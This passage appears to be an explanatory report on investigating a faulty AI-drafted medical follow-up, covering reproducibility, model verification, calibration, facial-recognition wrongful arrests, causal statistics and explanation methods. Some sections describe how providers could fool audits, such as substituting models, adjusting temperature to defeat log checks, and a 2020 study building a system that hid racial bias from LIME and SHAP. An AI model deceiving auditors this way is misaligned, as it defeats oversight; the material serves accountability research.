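A rounding shift of that size changes the outcome only if the random draw falls between 0.513 and 0.520, which happens about 7 times in 1,000. If the vendor had not logged the seed, the replay would use a fresh draw and write "refer" about 48 times in 100. Losing the seed therefore hampers the replay of a single choice like this one far more than rounding does. At temperature zero, the shift would not change the outcome, because "no follow-up" would still be the more likely option.

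### The price of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the batch effect by rewriting the server's routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new routines took 55 seconds to process a load that ordinary software processed in 26. After the lab improved one of the routines, the time fell to 42 seconds.

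Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. SGLang also lets each request carry its own seed, so that answers are repeatable above temperature zero. One user's request for a repeatable answer can still slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%.

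*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a fixed size while the model writes its answers. It does this because most ordinary fast routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided that the batch has the same shape. CoRun handled 15% to 324% more traffic than servers with specially written routines.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, November 2026) kept many fast routines and fixed the few values that determine which one the server picks. The time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two common serving programs. They also found that, without such measures, a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

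Xin and colleagues write a request's output as y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B). Here x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights (its trained numbers), D the deployment, including the serving software and processors, T the settings fixed in advance, and B the state of the batch. An output is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y. The new methods achieve this, but the other five terms must still match to reproduce an output. Zhao and colleagues likewise don't guarantee the same output across different processors or software versions. A vendor that wants to replay a draft a year later must recreate the whole set-up as well as find the seed.

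With costs this low, a vendor that runs its own model can hardly use expense to justify not making medical drafts repeatable. A vendor that buys access to another company's model, as in the hospital case, may not have that choice.

### What customers of hosted models get

OpenAI lets developers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced the answer. It promises only that outputs will be mostly repeatable. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same. Logging both is still worthwhile, because investigators can tell from a changed fingerprint that they are no longer testing the same system.

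Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much customers can rely on such settings. Suzuki sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two routes. Each request asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement, and the model had to choose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki repeated every request five times on each of two days, with temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

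Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and route changed their verdict on at least one request when it was repeated unchanged. The least consistent combination did so on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. Eight combinations rejected a temperature setting of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Quoted evidence varied more than verdicts. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. A replay may therefore reach the same recommendation without quoting the passage in the draft that the doctor says was convincing.

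Repeatability also depended on which company's service handled the request. With the same version and request settings, the full text of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied on 31 requests through Anthropic's service but only two through Amazon's. A log that records only the model's name is therefore not enough to identify the system that wrote the draft.

Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a single server. With batch-invariant routines, all 700 outputs matched byte for byte over two days. Without them, and with eight senders at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on five. The routines made the concurrent run take 18% longer. A vendor could offer a hospital this repeatability only if it ran the model itself and kept the same processor type and software settings.

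### Documents, retries and tools

A seed doesn't make the steps outside the model repeatable, so replaying them depends on what the vendor stored. The drafting tool assembles the model's input afresh each time, and some products also add notes saved from earlier sessions. Rebuilding that text a year later is unreliable even if every source document survives. In Suzuki's tests, the software that reads scanned pages and the search that finds relevant passages both gave varying results unless he made them repeatable too. When he processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of the 42 documents with scanned pages. If the vendor stores the assembled text, investigators can avoid this problem by sending it directly to the model.

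When software around the model cannot read an answer, it may ask again or substitute a default. In Suzuki's study, one OpenAI model with its reasoning turned down reached its length limit without a usable answer on 53 of 1,400 calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a test program that recorded a preset label, such as "investigate", whenever it found no permitted decision in the model's text. The saved records do not distinguish these defaults from the model's real choices. If the vendor's tool inserted "no follow-up needed" after an unreadable answer, the log would attribute to the model a recommendation it never wrote, and replaying the call any number of times would not explain it.

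Live tools return current data, which may have changed since the original run. If the drafting tool looked up the patient's earlier scans, a replay 14 months later would also find the scan that revealed the cancer. OpenAI released healthcare configurations in November 2026 that, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, search a dedicated index of medical sources. A replay next year would search whatever the index contains by then. Storing each tool call with its arguments and result, and feeding the stored results back during the replay, avoids this problem. It also prevents a replay from ordering a real scan. The logs behind *Replayable Financial Agents* kept the names of the tools but did not consistently keep the arguments and results, which ruled out a fuller replay.

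Whether a logged recommendation can be replayed depends on how the files are organised as well as what they contain. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) used 44 records of runs in which AI agents developed trading strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the auditor, a language model, had the files organised by stage and linked together. None could be replayed when the same files were unorganised or when the auditor had only the final results. The replays reused a saved proposal and reran only the surrounding checks. The same method would show whether the vendor's formatting code had dropped a line from the draft, without needing the model to reproduce the draft.

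### Checking an output without repeating it

Investigators may only need to know whether the model that the vendor names could have produced the logged text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test that follows the logged text instead of generating new text:

1. The checker runs the claimed model over the logged input and output, and computes the model's scores for every possible token at each position.
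2. The logged seed supplies the random numbers, which show the token that the model should have picked there.
3. If the logged token is the same, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the margin by which the expected token beat it.
4. The checker averages the scores and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

The checker tests each token using the logged text before it, so a rounding difference at one token does not affect the rest, as it would in a replay. In the worked example, the claimed model would rank "refer" above the logged "no follow-up", but by a margin small enough for rounding to explain. If the model gave "no follow-up" almost no chance, the margin would be large, and investigators would have reason to suspect the log or the stated model version.

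In honest runs, the checker's choice matched the logged token more than 98% of the time. The test could distinguish the claimed model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler losses of precision. When the checker and the provider used different processors, the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for one of the three models. A follow-up plan might be 300 tokens long, which would be enough to expose a badly compressed model, but investigators would need many drafts from the same period to find a small error in the settings.

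To run a logged recommendation again, a checker needs the weights, the sampling code, the seed and the complete input. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these. In the hospital case, the model company holds the weights, the vendor holds the template and perhaps the seed, and the hospital holds the scan report, so nobody could run the test alone. Without the seed, a checker can still measure how probable the logged text was under the claimed model, but Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text. A dishonest provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature.

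Outsiders can instead question a service many times and compare the spread of its answers with that of the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's own weights. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit in which about 46% of the unofficial services tested failed an identity check. Substitution therefore seems common enough to investigate. But such tests examine a service as it is today, so they cannot establish what it was running when the doctor saw the draft.

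Cryptographic methods are meant to let a company prove which model it ran without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a code computed from the weights that ties the company to them. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and then demands proof for some of the answers. Storing the data for these proofs slowed normal service by 1% or less, though checking one answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. The method caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model run at lower precision. These rates are high enough to catch a company that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, because the auditor can test thousands of answers, but a test of one patient's draft would be poor evidence of how it was produced. The company may also delete the stored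 data after a set period if nobody requests an audit, and 14 months is a long time to keep it.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and proved five of them in about 21 minutes. Anyone could check the proof in 46 seconds without the model's weights. Only three of the five parts were chosen at random, so a single faulty part outside the other two had less than a 2% chance of being selected. The proof was also for a whole-number version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time in their tests. A valid proof would therefore not show that the original model wrote the draft.

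Song's method works on models as they are run in practice and can also hide system prompts. On a very small model, a proof took about seven and a half minutes. But at the default setting, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation, and Song does not aim to detect small changes to the output. These methods protect customers from paying for one model and receiving a cheaper one. They cannot settle the hospital's dispute, which is about a few words, because an answer could still pass with those words changed.

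### Retired and silently updated models

All of these tests need the model that made the recommendation, and hosted models do not stay available for long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that in June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice that it would remove its older image models on 1 December. The patient's cancer was found 14 months after the visit, longer than that notice period. Suzuki notes that manufacturers must keep assessment records for medical devices for at least ten years, so a record could outlast many generations of the model it covers.

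The model behind a name can also change. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model, and its changelog says that regular updates will follow. The company recommends other models for finished products. If the vendor had used such a name anyway, the log could show the same model name before and after the change. Even a supposedly fixed name may not guarantee the same behavior. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day but changed one or two verdicts between the days, although its identifier stayed the same. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the company had changed the model, the servers or something else.

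A vendor using an open-weight model can keep its own copy, but it has to keep the exact file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular online collections of compressed open models and found that none recorded the software environment that had produced the files. The same original model can yield different compressed versions, so a vendor that logged the model's name but discarded the file might not be able to recreate that file.

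A model company may still have the old weights after it withdraws a model. Those weights would be enough for a test like DiFR, which tolerates small numerical differences, and for most experiments on what caused the draft. An exact replay also needs the old serving software and processors.

### What investigators need a replay for

If the log contains the draft as it appeared on the screen, the draft is the evidence of what the tool told the doctor, and a replay that produces "refer" does not cast doubt on it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety analysis program that stores hashes of every prompt and response because model providers do not guarantee identical reruns. *AEX* proposes that the model service itself attach evidence that a particular response belongs to a particular request, which would help if the vendor and the model company disagreed about what the model had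 returned. Somebody could still have altered a log, but an investigator would check for that by examining how the hospital stored it, not by running the model again.

To find out why the draft was wrong, investigators have to change something and see whether the draft changes. Suppose the old template would have given "no follow-up" a probability of 0.10, against 0.520 under the new one. With the logged draw of 0.515, the old template would have produced "refer", so the new template was a but-for cause of the bad draft. With a draw of 0.05, both templates would have produced "no follow-up". The edit would then have made no difference to this patient, even though it made bad drafts about five times as common. About 81% of the draws that produce a bad draft under the new template would have produced a correct one under the old.

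Rerunning the old template once with the logged seed would not establish whether the change of template affected the follow-up. The software uses one random draw for each token, so if the old template makes the opening of the draft a few words longer, a different draw decides the follow-up, and the result depends on incidental wording. Investigators do better to compare the probability of the follow-up under each template, using the model company's figures if it will disclose them, or by running each template many times.

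For that comparison, investigators need the model version that wrote the draft, the text of both templates and everything else the model received. They do not need the seed or an exact replay. Rounding might turn 0.520 into 0.513, but it would not hide a gap between 0.10 and 0.52. If the model company has withdrawn that version and will not run it again, investigators can test both templates on its successor. A large difference there would make the vendor's edit a more likely cause, but the vendor could fairly reply that a different model wrote the patient's draft.

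## What do confidence scores and alternative answers show?

Suppose the vendor's software had attached a confidence score of 0.93 to the draft that recommended no follow-up. The vendor might argue that nobody could have expected an error in a draft with such a high score, and the doctor might argue that the score justified accepting it in 11 seconds. Both would be treating 0.93 as the probability that the draft was right. Whether the score is that probability depends on how the software produced it, and developers use "confidence" for at least three different things.

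### Three numbers called confidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as scans with and without a nodule. It computes a raw score for each class and rescales the scores to add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but they don't necessarily match how often the program is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the scores of modern neural networks are usually too high. Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with known outcomes. A log should identify which score it holds, because the vendor's engineers may have stored the uncorrected score and shown doctors the corrected one.

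A language model's token probabilities measure how likely it is to write certain words. In the replay example, a probability of 0.520 for "no follow-up" meant that the tool would write those words about 52 times in 100, not that the patient had a 52% chance of needing no follow-up. The probability of one piece of advice can also be split between wordings. If the model gives "none" 0.40 and "not needed" 0.35, the log may show 0.40 for the word it chose, although the model had a 0.75 chance of giving that advice.

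Stated confidence is a number the model writes when the software asks how sure it is. The model generates this number like any other text, and the way the software asks can change it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Investigators who find a stated confidence of 93% in a log therefore need to see the prompt that produced it.

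### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is in fact right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated system scores at 0.8, 80% are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps:

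ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the band, and acc_b is the share of answers in the band that were right. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were defective. The model solved nine of the other 87.

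| Stated confidence | Problems | Solved | Average confidence | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.2305 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.1241 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.1070 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.0414 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.0103 |

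The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513. The model's average confidence was 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. The scores were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70. Ranking matters for fault because even if the drafting tool's scores were all far too high, an unusually low one would still have been a warning, and the vendor could have used the scores to decide which drafts to check first.

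ECE depends on how researchers draw the bands. If a model is 20 points too confident on half of its answers and 20 points too cautious on the other half, the errors can cancel out in a single wide band. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

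### How well calibrated are current models?

On average, recent models are too confident, but the size of the error varies greatly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, was last with 0.367. A vendor that switched to a newer but smaller model to save money could therefore make its confidence scores less reliable.

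How well confidence matches accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 had an average stated confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%.

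*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.12 and 0.40. Longer reasoning made calibration worse in that test, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. A vendor therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will improve calibration.

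The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant also seems to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the token probabilities of six models on multiple-choice questions and found that the ECE rose from 0.04–0.10 before this training to 0.11–0.42 after it. When they asked the chat versions to state a percentage for every possible answer, the ECE was 0.41 to 0.71. None of these studies tested follow-up plans for scan reports, so the vendor would have to measure its own tool's calibration.

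### What a logged 0.93 shows

A logged confidence score of 93% is good evidence of what the software showed the doctor if the log also records that the score reached the doctor's screen. Unless someone has checked the tool's past scores against patient outcomes, the score is poor evidence that the draft had a 93% chance of being right. How such a score affects the person reading it is a separate question about the doctor's conduct.

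One bad draft does not show that its confidence score was wrong, since about seven in every 100 drafts with a well-calibrated score of 0.93 should be wrong. Calibration describes a group of answers, and the choice of group can change the result. Suppose the vendor checks 1,000 drafts with a score of 0.93 and finds 930 right, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. For 900 of them, the scan report contained nothing that needed action, and 870 of those drafts were right. The other 100 reports listed a nodule, and only 60 of those drafts were right. For a patient with a nodule, a draft scored 0.93 would therefore have had a 60% chance of being right.

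This could hurt the vendor's case more than the doctor's. The doctor saw one score and could not check it, while the vendor could have checked thousands. A careful vendor would have looked separately at the patients for whom a mistake is dangerous.

### Candidate lists in police searches

Some systems return a ranked list of possible answers instead of one. Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with millions of stored photographs and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, usually with a similarity score for each. Several people have been wrongfully arrested after investigators saw only one name from the list.

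The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives the plaintiff's account of one such arrest. In December 2023 a sheriff's sergeant searched for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. According to the investigating officer's notes, the search produced a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The officer repeated the phrase when he applied for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

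As the complaint explains, such a score measures how close two coded faces are, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. The chance that a match is right also depends on the size of the database, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in a million photographs of innocent people scored 93 or more against the suspect's picture, the search would still return about 38 of them. If the culprit's photograph was also returned, each match would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of being his, and if he was not in the database, every match would be wrong.

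The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores, and that the officer did not ask. If so, the "93%" in the notes is strong evidence of what the officer and the judge were told, and counts against the sergeant for leaving out the rest. It doesn't excuse the officer, who had other reasons for doubt. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and number plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county. According to the complaint, the officer left both facts out of his request. If the candidate list still exists, it could strengthen the case against both men, for example by showing a local man with a score of 92.

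The manager also picked Dillon out of six photographs, which gave the officer a second piece of evidence. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, so the manager's choice largely repeated the match. According to the complaint, 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States followed false matches, and more than half of them involved a photo lineup. A hospital log can contain the same kind of false confirmation. If the vendor's software had a second model check the draft without the scan report, the log would show two approvals, but the second would add almost no evidence that the draft was correct.

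The candidate lists survived in the case of Robert Williams. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 over stolen watches and held him for thirty hours. The match came from the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition manager, Krystal Howard, later testified about the search in a deposition published by the ACLU (2024). Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates with scores out of 1,000, and Williams was on only one of the lists. The FBI's search returned no list, and Howard's unit did not ask why. The police had set no minimum score, so each list would have contained 243 faces however poor the matches were. The unit trained its examiners to ignore the scores and compare the faces themselves, and they could stop once they found a face they thought was right.

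Williams's absence from the second list gave the unit a reason for doubt at the time, though a fairly weak one, because the police had not paid for updates to that algorithm since about 2001. Even with the lists kept, Howard could not determine which of two versions of the first algorithm had run. She also testified that the unit takes no steps to give defence lawyers the results of searches that produced no lead, or that led to someone other than the person charged. Those results might help a defendant the most.

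Withholding records from defendants is an older problem. The Dillon complaint describes how Jacksonville officers arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale. The software had reported low confidence in the match, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph as the likely culprit. He maintained that the match was false but could not obtain enough records before trial to challenge it.

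Detroit has since changed its rules under a settlement described in the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. Examiners must now give detectives, courts and lawyers details of their searches, including anything that makes the results less reliable. The police may no longer hold a lineup based solely on a facial recognition lead.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The judge let the suit against the detective go ahead. According to the plaintiff, the police department's policy treated matches only as leads, so the detective could not easily claim he had not been warned.

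### Asking the model again

A language model doesn't return a list of candidates, but the vendor's software can generate several drafts with it and show the doctor one. If the log contained five drafts for the patient and four of them recommended a repeat scan, the vendor would have had a warning that day. If the software made only one draft, investigators can still get alternatives by running the tool again, but the new drafts show what the tool could have written, not what anyone knew when the doctor clicked.

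Agreement between drafts doesn't show that they are right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama was consistent on 98% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. If the new template reliably caused the model to leave out nodules, ten identical drafts would all contain the same mistake.

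Agreement between drafts is more informative for weaker models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 59% of all the questions correctly, but 81% of those it answered consistently. A vendor could reasonably ask for a closer check when drafts disagree, but be more cautious about relying on agreement.

### Comparing the two templates

Investigators can learn more by counting errors across repeated runs. Suppose they have the original model version and all the other inputs to the patient's draft, and they run each template 1,000 times. In this version of the case, where errors are rarer than in the replay example, the old template omits the follow-up 20 times and the new one 60 times. Reruns differ because the software samples its output at random, so these counts estimate how often each template would have failed this patient.

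The excess fraction is the share of errors under the new template that exceeds the old rate:

(60 − 20) / 60 ≈ 0.67

In most civil cases, claimants must show that their claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often express as a probability above 0.5. The excess fraction is above 0.5 when the new template more than doubles the error rate. On these figures, the edit was probably a but-for cause of the bad draft.

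The figure of 0.67 assumes that the reruns match the original conditions, and it is exact only if the edit never prevented an error. In that case, all 20 of the old errors would also have occurred under the new template, and the edit would have caused the other 40 of the 60. If the new wording would have corrected five of the old errors, only 15 of the 60 would have happened anyway, and the probability that the edit caused any one of them would be 45/60, or 0.75. If it would have corrected all 20, the probability would be 1. The excess fraction is therefore a lower bound on this probability.

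Chance also affects the counts. With 1,000 runs of each template, the 95% confidence interval for the excess fraction is about 0.45 to 0.80, which includes values below the legal threshold. With 10,000 runs each and the same rates, it narrows to between 0.61 and 0.72. Rerunning a short draft takes little compute, so the vendor could fairly object to a claim based on only 1,000 runs of each template.

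The 0.67 figure covers only the draft. Suppose there was a 0.9 chance that the doctor would have ordered the scan after a correct draft, and a 0.8 chance that the scan would have revealed the disease. If the three probabilities are independent, the chance that the edit led to the missed diagnosis is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.48. Courts generally ask whether each element is more likely than not, so the claim could meet that standard on every element even though the whole chain is slightly less likely than not.

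### When the reruns find no errors

If the vendor ran the old template 300 times and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of runs. If the hospital produces 1,000 drafts a day and a tenth of them concern findings that need follow-up, a 1% error rate on those would mean one missed follow-up a day on average.

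The same caution applies when the patient's lawyers use the clean runs. If the new template fails 6% of the time and the old one might fail 1% of the time, the excess fraction could be as low as (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83. That is well above 0.5, but it doesn't prove that the old template would have saved this patient.

### What the rates say about fault

A rise from 20 errors to 60 is good evidence that the edit made the tool worse for reports like this one. To show that the product was defective more generally, investigators would need to run both templates on many patients' reports, because the new wording might mishandle only this report.

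The rates also bear on foreseeability. The vendor could have run the comparison before releasing the edit, and it would have seen the increase. However, foreseeability also depends on how large a test the vendor could reasonably have been expected to run. In a test of 50 runs, the chance of at least one error would have been 95% with the new template and 64% with the old one. A test that small would probably have shown the vendor that its tool sometimes dropped follow-ups, but not that the edit had made this worse.

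Neither result shows that the vendor actually knew. To show that, investigators need its test reports or evidence of what its staff said. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in the Williams case quotes Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, as saying that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". His remark, made in 2020 after Williams's arrest, was an estimate and not a measured error rate, but it is evidence of what the department's leadership believed before Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff on another false match in 2023.

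### Can a rate prove the cause of one draft?

Even a perfectly measured rate does not show whether this patient's draft was one of the 40 errors the edit caused or one of the 20 that would have happened anyway, and the drafts may look identical. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a court should find causation on such figures alone.

In Smith v. Rapid Transit (1945), a driver in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her into a collision at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court ruled that this was not enough to hold the company liable, although it made the company the most likely culprit. In 1995, a US federal appeals court was more receptive to statistics in the Daubert litigation over the morning sickness drug Bendectin. It required the families to show that the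 drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because only then would the drug be more likely than not to have caused a particular child's defects.

Critics of relying on rates want evidence more closely connected to the event. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence should be causally connected to the particular fact in dispute. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher proposed a related test in 2012, based on whether the evidence would probably have been different if the claim were false. The rerun counts fail this test because investigators would still have counted 20 and 60 even if the old template would also have got this draft wrong.

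Those who accept error rates as evidence reply that all evidence is uncertain, including eyewitness testimony. If courts always refused rates, a vendor that tripled its errors might never have to pay, although it had caused two-thirds of the bad drafts. But a cut-off at 0.5 also gives strange results. A vendor whose edit raised the errors from 20 to 60 would pay for all 60, while one whose edit raised them from 20 to 39 would pay for none, because its excess fraction is 0.49. Some scholars would instead have the vendor pay each patient in proportion to the probability that the edit caused the error, which in the first case is two-thirds of the loss. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980, when it let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover from the drug's makers according to market share, because the women could not identify the manufacturer.

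The rerun evidence is stronger than the evidence about the bus because investigators would have tested the patient's own scan report on the same model, with the edit as the only difference between the two sets of runs. A court that accepted a doubled risk in a drug case would have little reason to reject it here, especially alongside other evidence such as a reasoning trace that mentions the new instruction.

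The log may also contain evidence about this particular draft. Suppose the model reaches the same point in the text under both templates, and there it omits the follow-up if the random draw is below 0.02 under the old template or below 0.06 under the new one. If the draw recovered from the logged seed is 0.045, the patient's draft is among the 40 errors that the edit caused. If it is 0.01, the model would have omitted the follow-up under either template, so the draft is among the other 20. If the templates lead to different wording before that point, the draws can't be compared in this way, and the court would have only the error rates.

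## Can an explanation of the recommendation be trusted?

With enough reruns, investigators can show that the vendor's edit made bad drafts more common without learning why the new wording had that effect. Patients and judges will still ask why. After a system gives an output, a tool or the system itself can produce a post-hoc explanation of why it did so. The log may also contain a reasoning trace, which the model wrote before it answered. Either account can be wrong even if it is detailed.

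### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the system towards its output. The best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). In their general form, both run the model many times on altered copies of the input, without looking inside it.

Suppose the radiologist had called the nodule "probably benign" and the vendor had newly instructed the model to list only findings that need action. Investigators run the model with and without each input and estimate how likely it is to write "no follow-up" in each case.

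| Template | Radiologist's words | Probability of "no follow-up" |
|---|---|---|
| Old | "Probably benign" deleted | 0.04 |
| New | "Probably benign" deleted | 0.08 |
| Old | "Probably benign" present | 0.10 |
| New | "Probably benign" present | 0.52 |

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Adding the instruction first raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.08, and adding it after the radiologist's words raises it from 0.10 to 0.52. The instruction's score is the average of these two increases, 0.04 and 0.42, which is 0.23. The same calculation gives "probably benign" a score of 0.25. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 0.04 to 0.52.

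LIME fits a simple formula that adds a fixed amount for each part present in an altered copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight, and the scores depend on those weights. If a copy with one part removed counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both removed counts a sixteenth, the best fit scores the instruction 0.34 and the radiologist's words 0.36.

Using either method, the vendor could accurately report that the radiologist's wording mattered slightly more than its own edit, but this would be misleading. The radiologist had written "probably benign" whichever template the vendor used, so the comparison relevant to the vendor's conduct is between the last two rows, where the edit raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.52. SHAP averages this increase with the edit's effect on a report the radiologist never wrote.

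The scores also depend on what replaces a removed part. Suppose investigators replace "probably benign" with "unchanged since last year" instead of deleting it, and the model then gives "no follow-up" a probability of 0.08 with the old template and 0.45 with the new one. SHAP now gives the instruction 0.395 and the radiologist's words 0.045. Neither calculation contains a mistake, so each side's expert would probably present the one that favors that side.

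### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank telling Mr Smith that he would have got the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. Software finds these explanations by searching for the closest alternative input that leads to a different decision.

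This resembles the but-for test but leaves out the step of identifying what someone may have done wrong. In the hospital case, the tool might have recommended a scan if the report had said 12 mm instead of 9 mm, if the radiologist had left out "probably benign", or if the vendor had kept the old template. Only the last change concerns something the vendor may have been wrong to do. The protocol required a repeat scan for a 9 mm nodule, and the radiologist had no duty to describe it in words that suited the software. A search for the closest alternative doesn't take duties into account, so it may well return the smallest edit to the radiologist's report. Most such searches would not consider the template, because they vary the data about the person and hold the system fixed.

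### When the parties are opponents

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several attribution methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and the practitioners they interviewed tended to settle such conflicts by rules of thumb. In a dispute over blame, this disagreement lets the party that produces the explanation choose which method's result to present.

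A company can also build a system to deceive the tools. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a person's data, and these often look unlike real data, such as a combination of age and criminal record that no real person has. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies and used it to build a system that judged real criminal defendants by race and the altered copies by an irrelevant feature. LIME usually reported the irrelevant feature as the main reason for a decision. The trick worked less well on SHAP.

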